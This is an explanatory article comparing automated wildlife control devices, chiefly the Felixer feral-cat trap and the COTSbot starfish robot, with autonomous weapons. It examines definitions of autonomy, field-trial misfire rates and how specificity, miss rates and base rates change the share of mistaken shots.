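# Target discrimination in wildlife control devices compared with autonomous weapons

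## Why compare a cat trap with an autonomous weapon?

The Felixer is an Australian machine that kills feral cats. It stands in one place, scans whatever walks past, and sprays poisonous gel at any animal that its software classifies as a cat. The cat licks the gel off its fur while grooming and dies a short time later. Nobody looks at a picture of the animal or approves the shot before the machine fires.

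Land managers want such a machine because cats kill an estimated 2.5 billion native Australian animals a year, according to the anthropologist Reardon-Smith's *The bush turkey among the cats* (2025). Older methods of controlling cats are trapping, shooting, fencing and poison bait. Any animal can eat a bait, whereas a Felixer doses only the animals it classifies as cats. Many native species also tolerate its toxin, known as 1080. But the machine's selectivity depends on accurate classification, and early Felixers fired on koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs.

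### The definition of an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Writers dispute the details, but the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats a nearly identical definition as the mostly accepted one. It also divides the weapon's operation into two steps. In selection, the system finds and identifies an object, as Israel's Iron Dome missile defence does by radar. In engagement, the system determines whether the object is a viable target, using readings such as its direction and speed.

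A Felixer does both. Its sensors detect a passing animal, its software classifies the animal as cat or non-cat, and the machine fires if the result is cat. A ranger activates the machine beforehand and has no part in the individual shot. The Felixer therefore meets every part of the definition except the word "weapon", if a weapon is something that armed forces use against people and military objects. The matching term for such machines is *automated wildlife control device*, meaning a machine that detects an animal, classifies it and takes lethal action against it without a person approving that action.

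*Warfare* sorts systems by the role of the human operator. A system is "in the loop" if a person must complete each action, "on the loop" if it acts partly by itself while a person can step in, and "out of the loop" if it selects and engages targets alone. The entry classes a sentry gun that fires at any moving object inside a set area as out of the loop, even though a commander can switch it off, because once activated it selects and engages targets on its own. A person may still be able to step in, the entry adds, but monitors and reacts far less well than the machine. The Felixer, which a ranger can also switch off, is a clearer case because nobody needs to be near the switch when a cat walks past.

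Galliott (2015), a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign against "killer robots", objected to the definition itself, arguing that no robot really kills without human intervention. The Felixer supports this view. Reardon-Smith watched a ranger in the rainforest of north Queensland repeatedly drag a shovel across the earth until the site was level enough for the machine. The same ranger had fitted a larger solar panel and battery to cope with the dim light, built an aluminium stand for the muddy ground, and laid artificial grass to keep mud off the sensors. Rangers and ecologists also generally run a Felixer for several months in photo-only mode, in which it classifies and photographs whatever passes but cannot fire. They switch it to active mode once it no longer misclassifies other animals as cats.

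But all of that work comes before the shot, and the definition concerns what happens after activation. Galliott's objection is a good reason not to picture a machine acting with no people behind it, but it does not show that anyone chose to kill this particular cat.

### The starfish robot as a test case

People have also built machines to kill pests other than cats. In September 2015 Queensland University of Technology announced COTSbot, an underwater robot that finds crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef and kills them by injection. The announcement, *New robot has invasive reef starfish in its sights* (2015), named Matthew Dunbabin as the robot's creator and attributed an estimated 40 per cent of the reef's total decline in coral cover to the starfish. The robot's first sea trials, in Moreton Bay, tested only its mechanical parts and navigation. The university later built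 a successor, RangerBot, which Hakai Magazine's *Sea-Star Murdering Robots Are Deployed in the Great Barrier Reef* described as designed for the same job.

COTSbot prompted one of the few published comparisons between a pest-control machine and a weapon. A text that circulates online as *Robot warriors* ranks COTSbot as "one of the world's most advanced autonomous weapons systems". The text probably comes from New Scientist's *Machines that Think* (2017), a popular guide to artificial intelligence. Neil Richardson's review in FE News credits the book to Douglas Heaven and six academic contributors. *Robot warriors* argues that COTSbot proves engineers can now build robots that select and kill their own targets, and that the uses in war and policing are obvious. It adds that the reef is a fairly harmless place to try out such a robot, and so offers "a chance to test claims about autonomy,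 accuracy, safety, hackability and so on".

COTSbot had more human supervision than the passage suggests. The passage describes it as shooting to kill with no questions asked and without any human involvement, but Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish* reports that researchers spent many trials with the robot tethered to a boat, watching through its cameras, verifying every starfish it identified and approving each injection. They let it inject by itself, while they monitored it, only after it had worked well under that supervision. So with the same robot, humans were in the loop in one set of trials and on the loop in another. Whether a machine counts as autonomous can depend as much on how people run it as on how they built it.

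COTSbot could also put off a decision when it was unsure what it was looking at. It took a photograph for a human to verify and added the answer to its memory, as The Independent's *Starfish that devastates the Great Barrier Reef to be hunted* reported. That delay is acceptable on a reef, but there is no time for it when a ship is under missile attack. Armed forces often want out-of-the-loop weapons for such situations, where human oversight is impossible or impractical.

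The comparison has one solid practical merit, which is that data on pest control devices are easier to get. Arms manufacturers dislike discussing the details of their machines, as *Robot warriors* points out, and the specifics are generally secret. People who control pests have much less to hide, so outsiders can get kinds of measurements for a starfish robot or a cat trap that they can rarely get for weapons.

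A harmless setting is also an easy one. Nobody jams COTSbot's navigation or paints other sea creatures to look like starfish, and nothing on the reef can surrender. A good result there shows that a machine can pick out its target when no one is trying to defeat it, which is easier than doing so on a battlefield. A bad result may apply more readily to weapons. If a device cannot tell bush turkeys from cats, there is little reason to expect a similar device to manage a harder task against people who are hiding from it. Even that inference is uncertain, because the failure might come from cheap sensors that an army would not buy.

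### From landmine to soldier

Cat traps and autonomous weapons both belong on a longer scale of autonomy. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Sparrow (2016) describes a spectrum of lethal autonomous operations. At one end is the antipersonnel mine, which Sparrow says "decides" when to explode using a pressure sensor, and at the other is a human being or a theoretical artificial intelligence with human capacities. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote an open letter calling for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, also described a continuum in an interview with Popular Science. The magazine's own examples were the landmine, as a very dumb robot, and the heat-seeking missile, as a slightly smarter one.

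Sparrow thinks the interesting part of the debate lies between two extremes. People who model autonomous weapons on landmines will not see why they are controversial, and people who require human capacities will conclude that there is nothing to worry about yet. Sparrow's working definition therefore adds to the usual condition, which is that the weapon must identify possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight. The weapon must also be complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. This extra condition is meant to exclude automatic systems such as Phalanx, the US Navy's anti-missile gun, which *Warfare* counts as an autonomous weapon.

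The Felixer arguably meets Sparrow's extra condition. Early models were triggered by a cat-like shape moving in a cat-like way. This was the machine's *target profile*, the set of sensor readings that a device treats as a target. When a wallaby matched the profile, the machine fired as designed, but the result still surprised the people who had installed it. The makers later added a camera that uses artificial intelligence to recognise cats. Sparrow's clearest example of an autonomous weapon is one whose behaviour depends largely on machine learning, so by this measure a cat trap may be closer to the human end of the scale than a naval gun is.

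Between Sparrow's two ends, the devices fall roughly in this order:

| Device | What sets it off |
|---|---|
| Antipersonnel mine | Pressure on a sensor |
| Sentry gun | Any moving object inside a set area |
| Early Felixer | A cat-like shape moving in a cat-like way |
| Felixer with camera, COTSbot | An image that the software recognises as a cat or a starfish |
| Human soldier | A judgement about who someone is and what they are doing |

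The order is based on the complexity of each machine's target profile, which is a poor guide to how deadly or modern the machine is. *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (New Scientist, 2026) cites a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry who described a test of such drones, which the report dates to two years earlier. The operators had set the drones to destroy anything in a given area. However sophisticated the drones were in flight, their target profile was about as crude as the sentry gun's, and much cruder than a cat trap's.

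### Two kinds of error

A machine that picks its own targets can make two kinds of error. It can strike a *non-target* (any animal, person or object it is not meant to strike), as when a Felixer sprays a koala, or it can let a true target pass, as when a cat walks by a Felixer without being sprayed.

Reducing false triggers tends to increase missed targets, and vice versa. A typical classifier scores how well each passing object matches the target profile, and someone has to choose the score at which the device fires. With a high threshold, the device sprays fewer koalas but more cats escape, and a low threshold has the opposite effect. At one extreme, a Felixer with a dead battery never harms a koala but misses every cat. At the other, a working landmine goes off under almost anyone who treads on it, whether soldier or child. The rate of either error therefore means little without the rate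 of the other.

The right score setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A missed cat keeps hunting, but it may come past again another night. A native animal that takes a dose of gel may survive, because many species tolerate 1080. The balance is different for a naval gun, since one missed missile can sink the ship, and a weapon that strikes a civilian does irreversible harm.

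### Target discrimination and distinction

Errors can be counted only after someone has decided what the right target is. For weapons, writers (Sparrow included) often use the word "discrimination" for two separate things. *Target discrimination* is a device's technical ability to tell its intended targets from everything else. *Distinction* is the law-of-war duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Engineers can measure target discrimination by putting objects in front of a sensor, but a sensor reading may not be enough to tell whether an attack complied with the duty of distinction.

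Sparrow gives examples in which recognising a weapon is not enough to identify a legitimate target. An autonomous weapon that targets armed men must distinguish an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, which is a hard problem of target discrimination. Even if engineers solved it completely, the weapon could not determine whether a man with a rifle was a combatant, because in many of the places where people are now fighting, men carry weapons as a matter of honour. Likewise, a perfect tank detector would report a decommissioned tank in a children's playground, because it still has the shape of a tank.

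The gap is much narrower with the Felixer, because the rangers want to kill cats and the software recognises cats. A small gap remains because Australians class cats as feral, stray or domestic, as Reardon-Smith notes, and a pet out at night has the same outline as a feral cat.

### Which lessons could carry over

The comparison is useful only if some lessons from low-stakes killing hold when the stakes are high. The lessons most likely to hold concern the machines and the places where people use them. Felixers were first used in the desert, and their mistakes came to light when land managers took them to rainforests and islands. A weapon moved from one theatre of war to another might well make similar mistakes, particularly as the technology overlaps. *Warfare* observes that the computer vision in consumer products and in weapons is very similar, though the training data may differ. Conservation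 has also adopted surveillance technology first built for military use.

Other lessons seem to apply only to animals. A cat does not gain protection by surrendering, and no enemy is trying to trick a Felixer into firing at the wrong target. Sparrow argues that even in restricted settings where a machine could discriminate well enough, using it would fail to respect the enemy's humanity. Trials on cats can reveal a machine's mistakes, but they cannot settle this objection, which would apply even if the machine made none.

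Very few writers have compared the two kinds of machine. Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser (2017), in *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots*, found that robots for environmental work had received "next to no attention" from ethicists of robotics. Their classification includes machines that act as a stand-in predator, which fairly describes COTSbot and the Felixer. In 2025, Reardon-Smith cited the anthropologist Emily Wanderer's observation that the ethical worries people raise about facial recognition are generally absent when it is used on animals. The evidence is therefore scattered. Ecologists have measured how often the devices misfire, and lawyers and philosophers have argued over what a weapon must be able to tell apart. The COTSbot passage, a few lines in a popular book, is a rare direct comparison.

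## How often do automated wildlife devices pick the wrong target?

The Felixer's error rate depends mostly on which animals live nearby. In the main field trials, no Felixer targeted a person or a car. The device wrongly targeted kangaroos and wallabies a few times, and it targeted Tasmanian devils, native carnivores that overlap with cats in size and behaviour, in almost a quarter of their passes. Missed cats are far more common than wrong targets, and recent models have missed more than half of the cats that passed.

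Two rates describe these errors. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-target encounters in which the device fires, or would have fired if armed. The *miss rate* is the share of targets that the device lets pass.

### How a Felixer recognises a cat

The early Felixer had four infrared laser beams, each of which measured the distance to whatever crossed it. Its software checked how and when an animal broke the beams, rather than comparing the animal with a picture of a cat. *Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming "Trap"* (Read, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) describes two activation beams and two blocking beams. The machine could fire only while an animal was breaking both activation beams at once. The blocking beams, one high and one near the ground, stopped it from firing.

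Together the beams measure an animal's size and shape. Animals less than 230 millimetres tall pass under the activation beams, while those taller than 460 millimetres break the upper blocking beam, which rules out adult humans, large dogs and kangaroos standing upright. An animal also has to be more than 250 millimetres long, with a gap of more than 60 millimetres between its belly and the ground. The low blocking beam checks this gap to exclude koalas, wombats and brush-tailed possums, which are about as big as a cat but have shorter legs. A cat's legs also cross the low beam, but only after its body has reached the first activation beam, and the software takes this order into account.

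The software then checks the animal's pace. Most cats and foxes took between 250 and 600 milliseconds to get from the first activation beam to the second, so Read and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum time to suit a cat's walk. The animal must also be roughly side-on for the gel to land on its flank, so the software requires it to break both beams at nearly the same distance from the machine. If something tall breaks the upper beam, the Felixer shuts down for about a minute in case the animal crouches and is mistaken for a cat.

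All of this takes about 150 milliseconds. The machine fires within another 40 milliseconds, and the gel leaves at 60 metres per second, fast enough to hit a walking cat four metres away.

Newer Felixers combine an artificial intelligence camera with lidar (laser range-finding), according to *Feral cat management tool*, an online guide to the device. Developers train the system on a database of images to tell cats from the other species in an area. The camera can therefore use features that four laser beams cannot detect, such as the shape of an animal's head or the pattern of its coat.

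### The first field trials

Read and colleagues tested the beam version in 2017 at five sites in South Australia, from sandy desert to the farmland and forest of Kangaroo Island. They put four Felixers at each site for 50 to 120 days. Everywhere except Kangaroo Island, they ran the machines in photo-only mode for at least two weeks before arming them. On Kangaroo Island, they kept the machines in photo-only mode and also tested them on chickens, turkeys and a co-author's dogs.

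The Felixers classified 82 per cent of 66 cat detections as targets, along with all five foxes, which the makers also wanted to kill. They made no errors with 269 people, 226 vehicles or 95 brush-tailed possums. Their mistakes were concentrated in four groups:

| Non-target | Wrongly targeted | Encounters | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poultry | 11 | 62 | 18% |
| Tammar wallabies | 21 | 218 | 10% |
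| Dogs | 2 | 25 | 8% |
| Kangaroos | 8 | 189 | 4% |

That makes 42 errors in roughly 1,260 non-target encounters, or about 3 per cent. All 42 errors happened in photo-only mode, so no animal was sprayed by mistake.

Read and colleagues used the sensor logs to work out why most of the errors happened. A rock blocking the low beam at one site caused most of the errors with wallabies. Some kangaroos crouched below the upper beam and took more than a second to cross both activation beams. One of the dogs was a pug with proportions much like a cat's, and the other was a larger dog that crouched. Large walking birds broke the beams in an order that the software accepted. The makers planned to narrow the range of accepted speeds and raise the low beam.

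Read and colleagues did not expect wallabies to suffer from such mistakes, because native animals tolerate the poison and groom themselves less than cats do. But they list the dose that kills half of tammar wallabies as about a third of one cartridge, compared with eight cartridges for red kangaroos. Government researchers in Western Australia later put the figure for the local subspecies of tammar at more than eight of the newer, smaller doses. The Western Australian animals may have evolved among native plants that contain the toxin, in which case a misfire that could kill a tammar in another state might not harm them.

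Read also has a stake in the results. According to the paper, his company, Ecological Horizons, invented the Felixer and holds the patent, and another co-author worked for the firm that designed and built the machines. The team still published the errors for each species, which makes the figures easier to trust than a single success rate would be.

The first large live trial recorded no wrong shots. Moseby, McGregor and Read (2020), in *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, put 20 improved Felixers in a fenced desert paddock of 26 square kilometres for six weeks. The standard they set beforehand required the machines to fire at more than 60 per cent of cats and fewer than 5 per cent of non-targets. The Felixers fired at 33 of 43 cats, or 77 per cent, and at none of the 1,024 non-targets that passed.

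This was an easy test, though. The 1,024 included 358 birds, 201 vehicles, 165 burrowing bettongs (small hopping marsupials) and 246 things that nobody could identify. Two of the 20 machines recorded most of the birds, mainly small species that kept standing in front of them. The list has no wallabies, kangaroos, poultry or dogs, the groups behind every error in the earlier trial. The result shows that Felixers were safe for the animals in that paddock, and earlier photo-only trials on the same reserve had already suggested this. The researchers declared no conflict of interest, although they acknowledged in the paper that a contractor built the machines under Read's direction.

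Natural Resources Kangaroo Island's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete* reports a similar outcome from a live trial on a Kangaroo Island farm, where six Felixers fired at 13 of 20 cats and at none of the other animals in more than 1,300 encounters. Few of these trials have been on farms. The Peel-Harvey Catchment Council (2023) described its own trial, on farmland and bush near Dryandra in Western Australia, as one of only two on private property. There is therefore little evidence about livestock and dogs, and even less about pet cats, since Read and colleagues kept their live machines at least five kilometres from any house.

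### Tasmanian devils

The Felixer faced a much harder test in Tasmania, because the native carnivores there are built more like cats. Rickards, Read and colleagues (*Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, 2022) ran Felixers in a non-lethal mode at nine field sites and two wildlife sanctuaries in Tasmania and one site in New South Wales. They recorded 4,376 passes by identifiable animals.

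The Felixers would have fired at Tasmanian devils in about 122 of 528 passes (23.10 per cent). They did far better with quolls, which are smaller spotted carnivores, targeting spotted-tailed quolls in one of 507 passes (0.19 per cent) and eastern quolls in none of 154. They targeted common wombats in 12 per cent of passes, but that was only three of 25.

The Felixer's false-positive rate for devils, which nobody had tested before, was more than a hundred times its rate for another marsupial carnivore in the same region. Averaging the earlier trials would not have predicted this. Rickards and colleagues concluded that the Felixer could not reliably identify devils as non-targets, and called for the planned camera version to be tested on devils before anyone relied on it. Their paper reports the worst published result, and the involvement of Read, the device's inventor and one of the paper's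 authors, did not prevent its publication.

Trials on a single species can also give very good results. Chambers, Dunlop and Wayne (2020) tested Felixers on numbats, small endangered marsupials that eat termites, before using the devices in forest where numbats live (*Felixer™ Grooming Trap Non-Target Safety Trial*). They set the machines to photo-only mode in pens at Perth Zoo. Numbats set off the sensors 793 times, and the machines classified every one as a non-target. In 776 of those cases, the animal had broken the low blocking beam. However, all 793 detections came from the same four captive males, so they are weaker evidence than 793 independent tests would be.

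### Two long trials with live poison

*Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23* (Wayne, Chambers and colleagues, 2023), the largest Western Australian study, followed from the zoo trial. It used up to eight beam-only Felixers at a time in the jarrah forests of the south-west, first in photo-only mode and then with live poison. Most of its authors worked for the state conservation department, which had bought the machines, and the others worked for a regional land-management body. Read reviewed the report but was not an author.

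In conservative mode, the Felixers applied strict tests of height, speed and leg movement. Standard mode relaxed these tests to catch more cats. Over the whole project, the Felixers wrongly targeted one of 4,296 non-targets in conservative mode and 28 of 3,733 in standard mode. The same model's false-positive rate was therefore about thirty times higher in standard mode, though the sites and animals differed too. The conservative figure includes the 793 numbat detections from the zoo.

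The live results are a better guide to performance in use. In conservative mode, the armed Felixers fired at none of 2,110 non-targets. In standard mode, they fired at seven of 1,645, or 0.43 per cent: four woylies (small native bettongs), two western grey kangaroos and a tammar wallaby. The gel hit the woylies only on the tail, and Wayne and colleagues judged that none of the seven animals was at risk of dying.

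Roughly one shot in four during that standard-mode trial hit or grazed a native animal, despite the 0.43 per cent rate, because there were few cats in the forest to shoot at. The machines fired at five cats and 14 foxes.

Australia's pesticide regulator allows a false-positive rate of up to 0.5 per cent and exempts some species that tolerate the poison well, including woylies and western grey kangaroos. Leaving these two species out reduces the seven errors to one and the official rate to 0.06 per cent. That rate is a reasonable basis for estimating how many animals the poison might kill, but a poor measure of how well the machine recognises cats, because it omits exempt animals that the software mistook for cats.

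*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) describes the longest trial, which ran up to nine live Felixers for 30 months in the desert of Sturt National Park, New South Wales. The machines recorded 17,425 events, including 1,144 passes by cats, and fired at 292 of those cats. They also fired at one fox and made 11 mistakes. The reported target specificity was 99.93 per cent.

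Eight of the 11 mistaken targets were red kangaroos and one was a euro, another kind of kangaroo. All nine were moving slowly on all fours, much like the crouching kangaroos of 2017. The other two were a greater bilby, which is a rabbit-sized marsupial, and a tumbleweed that rolled past in a dust storm. The Felixers fired at none of the 273 people and 2,389 vehicles that went by.

About 70 per cent of the non-target events were small rodents, vehicles or objects such as blowing debris, which hardly ever resemble a cat, so the headline figure depends heavily on what passed the machines. The kangaroo figures are more informative. The machines fired in 0.41 per cent of kangaroo passes in conservative mode and 2.25 per cent, or five of 222, in standard mode. The park authority seems to have expected this difference, since it allowed only conservative mode for the first 24 months.

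Read founded Thylation, which develops the Felixer, and is its unpaid chief executive and a shareholder. Moseby, who also worked on the Sturt trial, holds shares through Ecological Horizons. Pedler and colleagues declare both interests and state that neither Read nor Moseby collected or analysed the Felixer data or had final editorial control. The Western Australian researchers, who declared no such interest, found live false-positive rates of the same order, so there is little sign that ownership distorted the numbers.

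### The camera model

Pedler and colleagues also ran the first published comparison of the beam and camera models. The camera model did not fire at any non-targets in 601 trap nights (one trap night is one machine in place for one night). The two older beam models made all 11 errors, in 4,723 trap nights. This is encouraging, but the camera model's record could be partly luck, since one would expect only one or two errors in 601 nights at the older models' average rate. The trial also took place in a desert with no devils, wombats or koalas.

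Better evidence may come from Western Australia, where the conservation department tested camera-equipped Felixers in the same forests for just over a year across 2025 and 2026. In *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats*, Manda Page, who runs a regional body that supported the work, reports that cat activity fell but gives no counts of wrong targets. The researchers were still analysing the data. The full counts matter because Page's summary of the earlier trial left out the weaker results. Page mentions a reduction in cat activity of up to 49 per cent, but Wayne and colleagues found changes ranging from a 49 per cent fall to a 4 per cent rise, and a significant fall relative to an untreated site in only one of four trials.

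The Australian Wildlife Conservancy (AWC), which helped to develop the camera system, has been more confident, putting its rate of non-target detections at "almost zero". This fits the Sturt result, but it cannot replace a count of errors for each species. Reardon-Smith also found that rangers retrain the system for each new place. A good result in one forest may therefore not hold in the next.

Makers of other devices have published less. COTSbot's developers claimed a detection rate above 99 per cent for crown-of-thorns starfish. That rate measures how many of the starfish the robot finds, and doesn't show how often it would inject something else. People approved each injection in the early supervised trials, so those trials tested the robot and the person together.

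New Zealand has a comparable trap for possums, the AT520-AI. As an animal approaches, a camera takes a series of images and the software classifies each in about a twentieth of a second. Jonathan Clark of FTP Agriculture told the NZ Herald that the trap arms itself only after it has identified a target species. This is a sensible safeguard because the trap is harmless by default, but Clark was describing a design, not a measured error rate. The Felixer still has by far the best evidence.

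### The cats that got away

As Felixers became less likely to fire at other animals, they also fired at a smaller share of cats. The first column of figures below gives the share of cat passes that led to a shot or, in photo-only mode, would have led to one.

| Trial | Cats targeted | Non-targets wrongly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Read and colleagues, mostly photo-only | 82% of 66 | 42 of about 1,260 |
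| Moseby and colleagues, live | 77% of 43 | 0 of 1,024 |
| Natural Resources Kangaroo Island, live | 65% of 20 | 0 of over 1,300 |
| Wayne and colleagues, live, conservative | 31% of 80 | 0 of 2,110 |
| Wayne and colleagues, live, standard | 42% of 12 | 7 of 1,645 |
| Pedler and colleagues, live, conservative | 20–23% | 4 of 979 kangaroos |
| Pedler and colleagues, live, standard | 40–43% | 5 of 222 kangaroos |
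| Pedler and colleagues, live, camera model | 44% of 123 | 0 in 601 trap nights |

Pedler and colleagues attribute much of the decline to software changes after the early trials that made the machines less likely to fire. They think the earlier machines would have scored about as low with the later software. In conservative mode, the Felixers in Sturt National Park failed to fire at almost four in five passing cats. A young cat that had got into a fenced reserve walked past Felixers six times without being shot, possibly because it was small, and died only after the seventh pass.

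The device can recognise a cat and still not fire, because the software also checks whether the animal is moving too fast or at too sharp an angle for the gel to land properly. In the 2017 trial, six of the 12 missed cats had walked past at an angle, five had passed where sloping ground interrupted the low beam, and one was too small. A person looking at the photographs would have recognised all 12 as cats, but might still have decided not to fire at some of them.

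The camera seems to have eased this trade-off. In Sturt, the device fired at about as many cats with the camera as it did in standard mode, and made none of standard mode's errors, but it still missed 56 per cent of the cats.

Photo-only trials may also overestimate how well the machines identify cats. In the jarrah forest, the conservative setting identified 52 per cent of cats in photo-only mode but only 31 per cent when armed. Wayne and colleagues suspect that a resident cat gets used to an unarmed machine and walks past it repeatedly, side-on and at a steady pace, so the same easy target is counted several times. An armed machine kills such a cat or scares it away after the first shot.

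### Baits and leg-hold traps

Most of the older methods that land managers would otherwise use are much less selective. Poison baits are the clearest example. Read and colleagues note that non-target animals have taken more than 95 per cent of baits in some studies. In the same jarrah forest where the Felixers ran, cats took about 0.1 per cent of the baits made for them, and non-target animals took between 67 and 88 per cent. According to Pedler and colleagues, foxes and wild dogs took none of the meat baits laid for them in one study in Sturt National Park, while birds carried off 57.5 per cent, some into unbaited areas.

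Those percentages are not directly comparable with the Felixer's 0.07 per cent rate of wrong shots in Sturt, because the bait figures are shares of the poison laid, while the Felixer's is a share of everything that went past. A closer comparison is the share of Felixer doses that went to something other than a cat or fox. This was 11 of 304 shots (3.6 per cent) in Sturt and seven of 26 (27 per cent) in the standard-mode trial in the jarrah forest. The Felixer still does much better than baits on this measure, but the gap is far smaller than the one between the headline figures.

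Leg-hold traps also often catch the wrong animal, even when experts set them. In the jarrah forest, the state's most experienced cat trappers set them on raised platforms designed to keep other animals out. Wayne and colleagues report that the traps caught about six cats and 48 non-target animals per thousand trap nights. Of the non-target animals, 45 per cent were injured and 12 per cent died. Most of the native animals that the report names were chuditch, a threatened quoll. Felixers in the same forest detected chuditch 503 times and never targeted one.

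Wayne and colleagues put the comparable rate for live Felixers in standard mode at about one non-target animal per thousand trap nights. They appear to have counted only the tammar wallaby and left out the six animals from exempt species, even though the trappers' catch includes woylies. Counting all seven gives about 11 per thousand, less than a quarter of the rate for leg-hold traps, with no deaths expected. Moseby and colleagues considered the Felixer more selective than any other method of cat control except shooting, in which a person looks at the animal before firing.

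## What does a figure such as 99.93% measure?

The 99.93 per cent that Pedler and colleagues reported for the Felixers in Sturt National Park is a *specificity*, which is one minus the false-positive rate. It measures how often the machines held their fire when something other than a cat or fox went past. It says nothing about how many cats they missed, or how likely any given shot was to be a mistake. The likelihood of a mistaken shot has its own measure, the *false discovery rate*, which is the share of all firings that were at non-targets. The same trial gives a very different figure for each:

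| Measure | What it counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Non-targets that the machine let pass | 16,266 of 16,277 | 99.93% |
| False discovery rate | Shots that were at non-targets | 11 of 304 | 3.6% |
| Miss rate | Cats that the machine let pass | 852 of 1,144 | 74.5% |

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is no better as a summary. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that it treats a missed target and a false alarm as equally important. The Felixers in Sturt made the right decision in 95.0 per cent of events. A Felixer that never fired would have scored 93.4 per cent, because so few of the events involved cats, and its specificity would have been 100 per cent. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state and justify the accuracy measures they used. The Act does not cover military systems,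 but a buyer of weapons would have good reason to ask for the same information.

### What counts as a non-target event

Small rodents (5,519 events), vehicles (2,389) and triggers with no obvious animal, such as blown debris (3,527), made up most of the 16,277 non-target events in Sturt. Thousands of correct decisions about mice mainly show that the laser beams are at the right height. Taking out these easy cases changes the result:

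| Events counted | Wrong shots | Events | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-targets | 11 | 16,277 | 99.93% |
| Without small rodents, vehicles and debris | 10 | 4,842 | 99.79% |
| Only mammals of bandicoot size or larger, without people | 10 | 2,343 | 99.57% |
| Only kangaroos | 9 | 1,378 | 99.35% |

Every row is above 99 per cent, so the Felixers did well by any of these counts. But the error rate in the last row is almost ten times the rate in the first because the two rows differ in what counts as a test. The machines and their mistakes are nearly the same in both.

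In Tasmania, Rickards and colleagues were stricter about which activations they counted. Their Felixers' sensors went off 6,650 times, and they excluded activations by people, vehicles, vegetation or anything unidentifiable, which left 4,376. They then gave a separate rate for each species. The Felixers made 122 errors with Tasmanian devils, or 23 per cent of devil passes. Dividing those errors by all 6,650 activations would have given 1.8 per cent and made the danger to devils easy to overlook.

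A weapon's test results could be misleading in the same way. A weapon that could not distinguish a rifle from a spade would still have a high specificity in a trial on a range full of trees, sheep and parked trucks. The useful figure is the error rate for the things the sensor is most likely to mistake for targets.

### The effect of the base rate

Even a specificity calculated from hard cases does not tell anyone how many of the shots will be wrong. That also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all encounters that are with true targets. Pedler and colleagues ran their trial in three places, and cats were much more common in some than in others:

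| Place | Base rate (cats and foxes) | Specificity | Shots at targets | Shots at non-targets | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open park | 4.5% | 99.94% | 102 | 5 | 4.7% |
| Partly fenced zone | 10.5% | 99.92% | 190 | 5 | 2.6% |
| Fenced reserve | 0.4% | 99.95% | 1 | 1 | 50% |

One young cat made all seven cat passes in the fenced reserve, and a Felixer shot it on the seventh. The only other shot there was at a greater bilby, one of the threatened marsupials that the reserve exists to protect. The Felixer that shot the bilby was in standard mode, and staff had dragged the track in front of it smooth to look for cat prints.

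The reserve had the highest specificity of the three places but also the highest false discovery rate. Two shots are too few to make the 50 per cent a reliable estimate, but the result was not surprising. At the trial's average error rates, the expected number of shots in the reserve was about 1.8 at cats and 1.3 at everything else.

The general formula follows from Bayes' rule, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies to people whom a surveillance system flags as targets. If π is the base rate, s the share of true targets that the system flags and q the false-positive rate, then:

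false discovery rate = q(1 − π) ÷ [sπ + q(1 − π)]

The proportion of wrong shots is the number of shots at animals other than cats divided by the total number of shots. Suppose that a million animals pass Felixers with the Sturt error rates, and that one in every 1,000 is a cat. The machines fire at 25.5 per cent of the 1,000 cats (255 shots) and 0.068 per cent of the 999,000 other animals (about 675 shots). About 73 per cent of the shots are therefore wrong, although the specificity is still 99.93 per cent. Half the shots would be wrong if roughly one animal in 380 were a cat.

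The missed cats increase the share of shots that are wrong, because they reduce the number of correct shots. If the Felixers fired at every cat and made the same 675 mistakes, 40 per cent of the shots would be wrong.

If a weapon with the same two error rates scanned a million people, 1,000 of them fighters, it would fire at 255 fighters and 675 civilians. Its makers could truthfully advertise a specificity of 99.93 per cent. This is an illustration, since nobody has measured those rates for a weapon, but the low base rate is realistic for many wars. A post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog describes modern conflict as full of fighters without uniforms who move and hide among civilians. Where almost everything in range is a true target, as with missiles coming at a warship, the same error rates would produce very few wrong shots.

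The nearest real example is an unarmed tool for finding people. The US National Security Agency's *SKYNET* slides, which The Intercept published, describe how the agency searched phone records from Pakistan for couriers. Its classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent, but only "if we're allowed to miss half of them", in the words of one slide. The agency had about 55 million phones to search, so that rate implies about 99,000 false alarms. If 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, the classifier would find 500 of them, and more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. With 10,000 couriers, about 95 per cent would be false.

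The 99,000 is calculated from the error rate, and the NSA may have pursued far fewer people by starting with the highest scores. The error rates are also uncertain. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, the test used seven known targets and a random sample of 100,000 phone users. The NSA trained the classifier on six of the targets and tested whether it could find the seventh. A miss rate based on seven people could easily be far off. The NSA also assumed that nobody in the random sample was a target.

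### What zero errors prove

No Felixer fired at a person in 269 passes in the 2017 trial or in 273 passes in Sturt. These results are reassuring, but a short run without errors can be consistent with a wide range of error rates.

*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) gives the medical example of Casey, a baby who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about one newborn in 250,000. The test was new, and the 13,000 babies screened before her had all tested negative. If the test never gave false positives, Casey certainly had the disorder. But the record was also consistent with a false positive rate of one in 13,000, which would mean the chance that she had it was only 4.9 per cent. Follow-up tests showed that she did not have the disorder.

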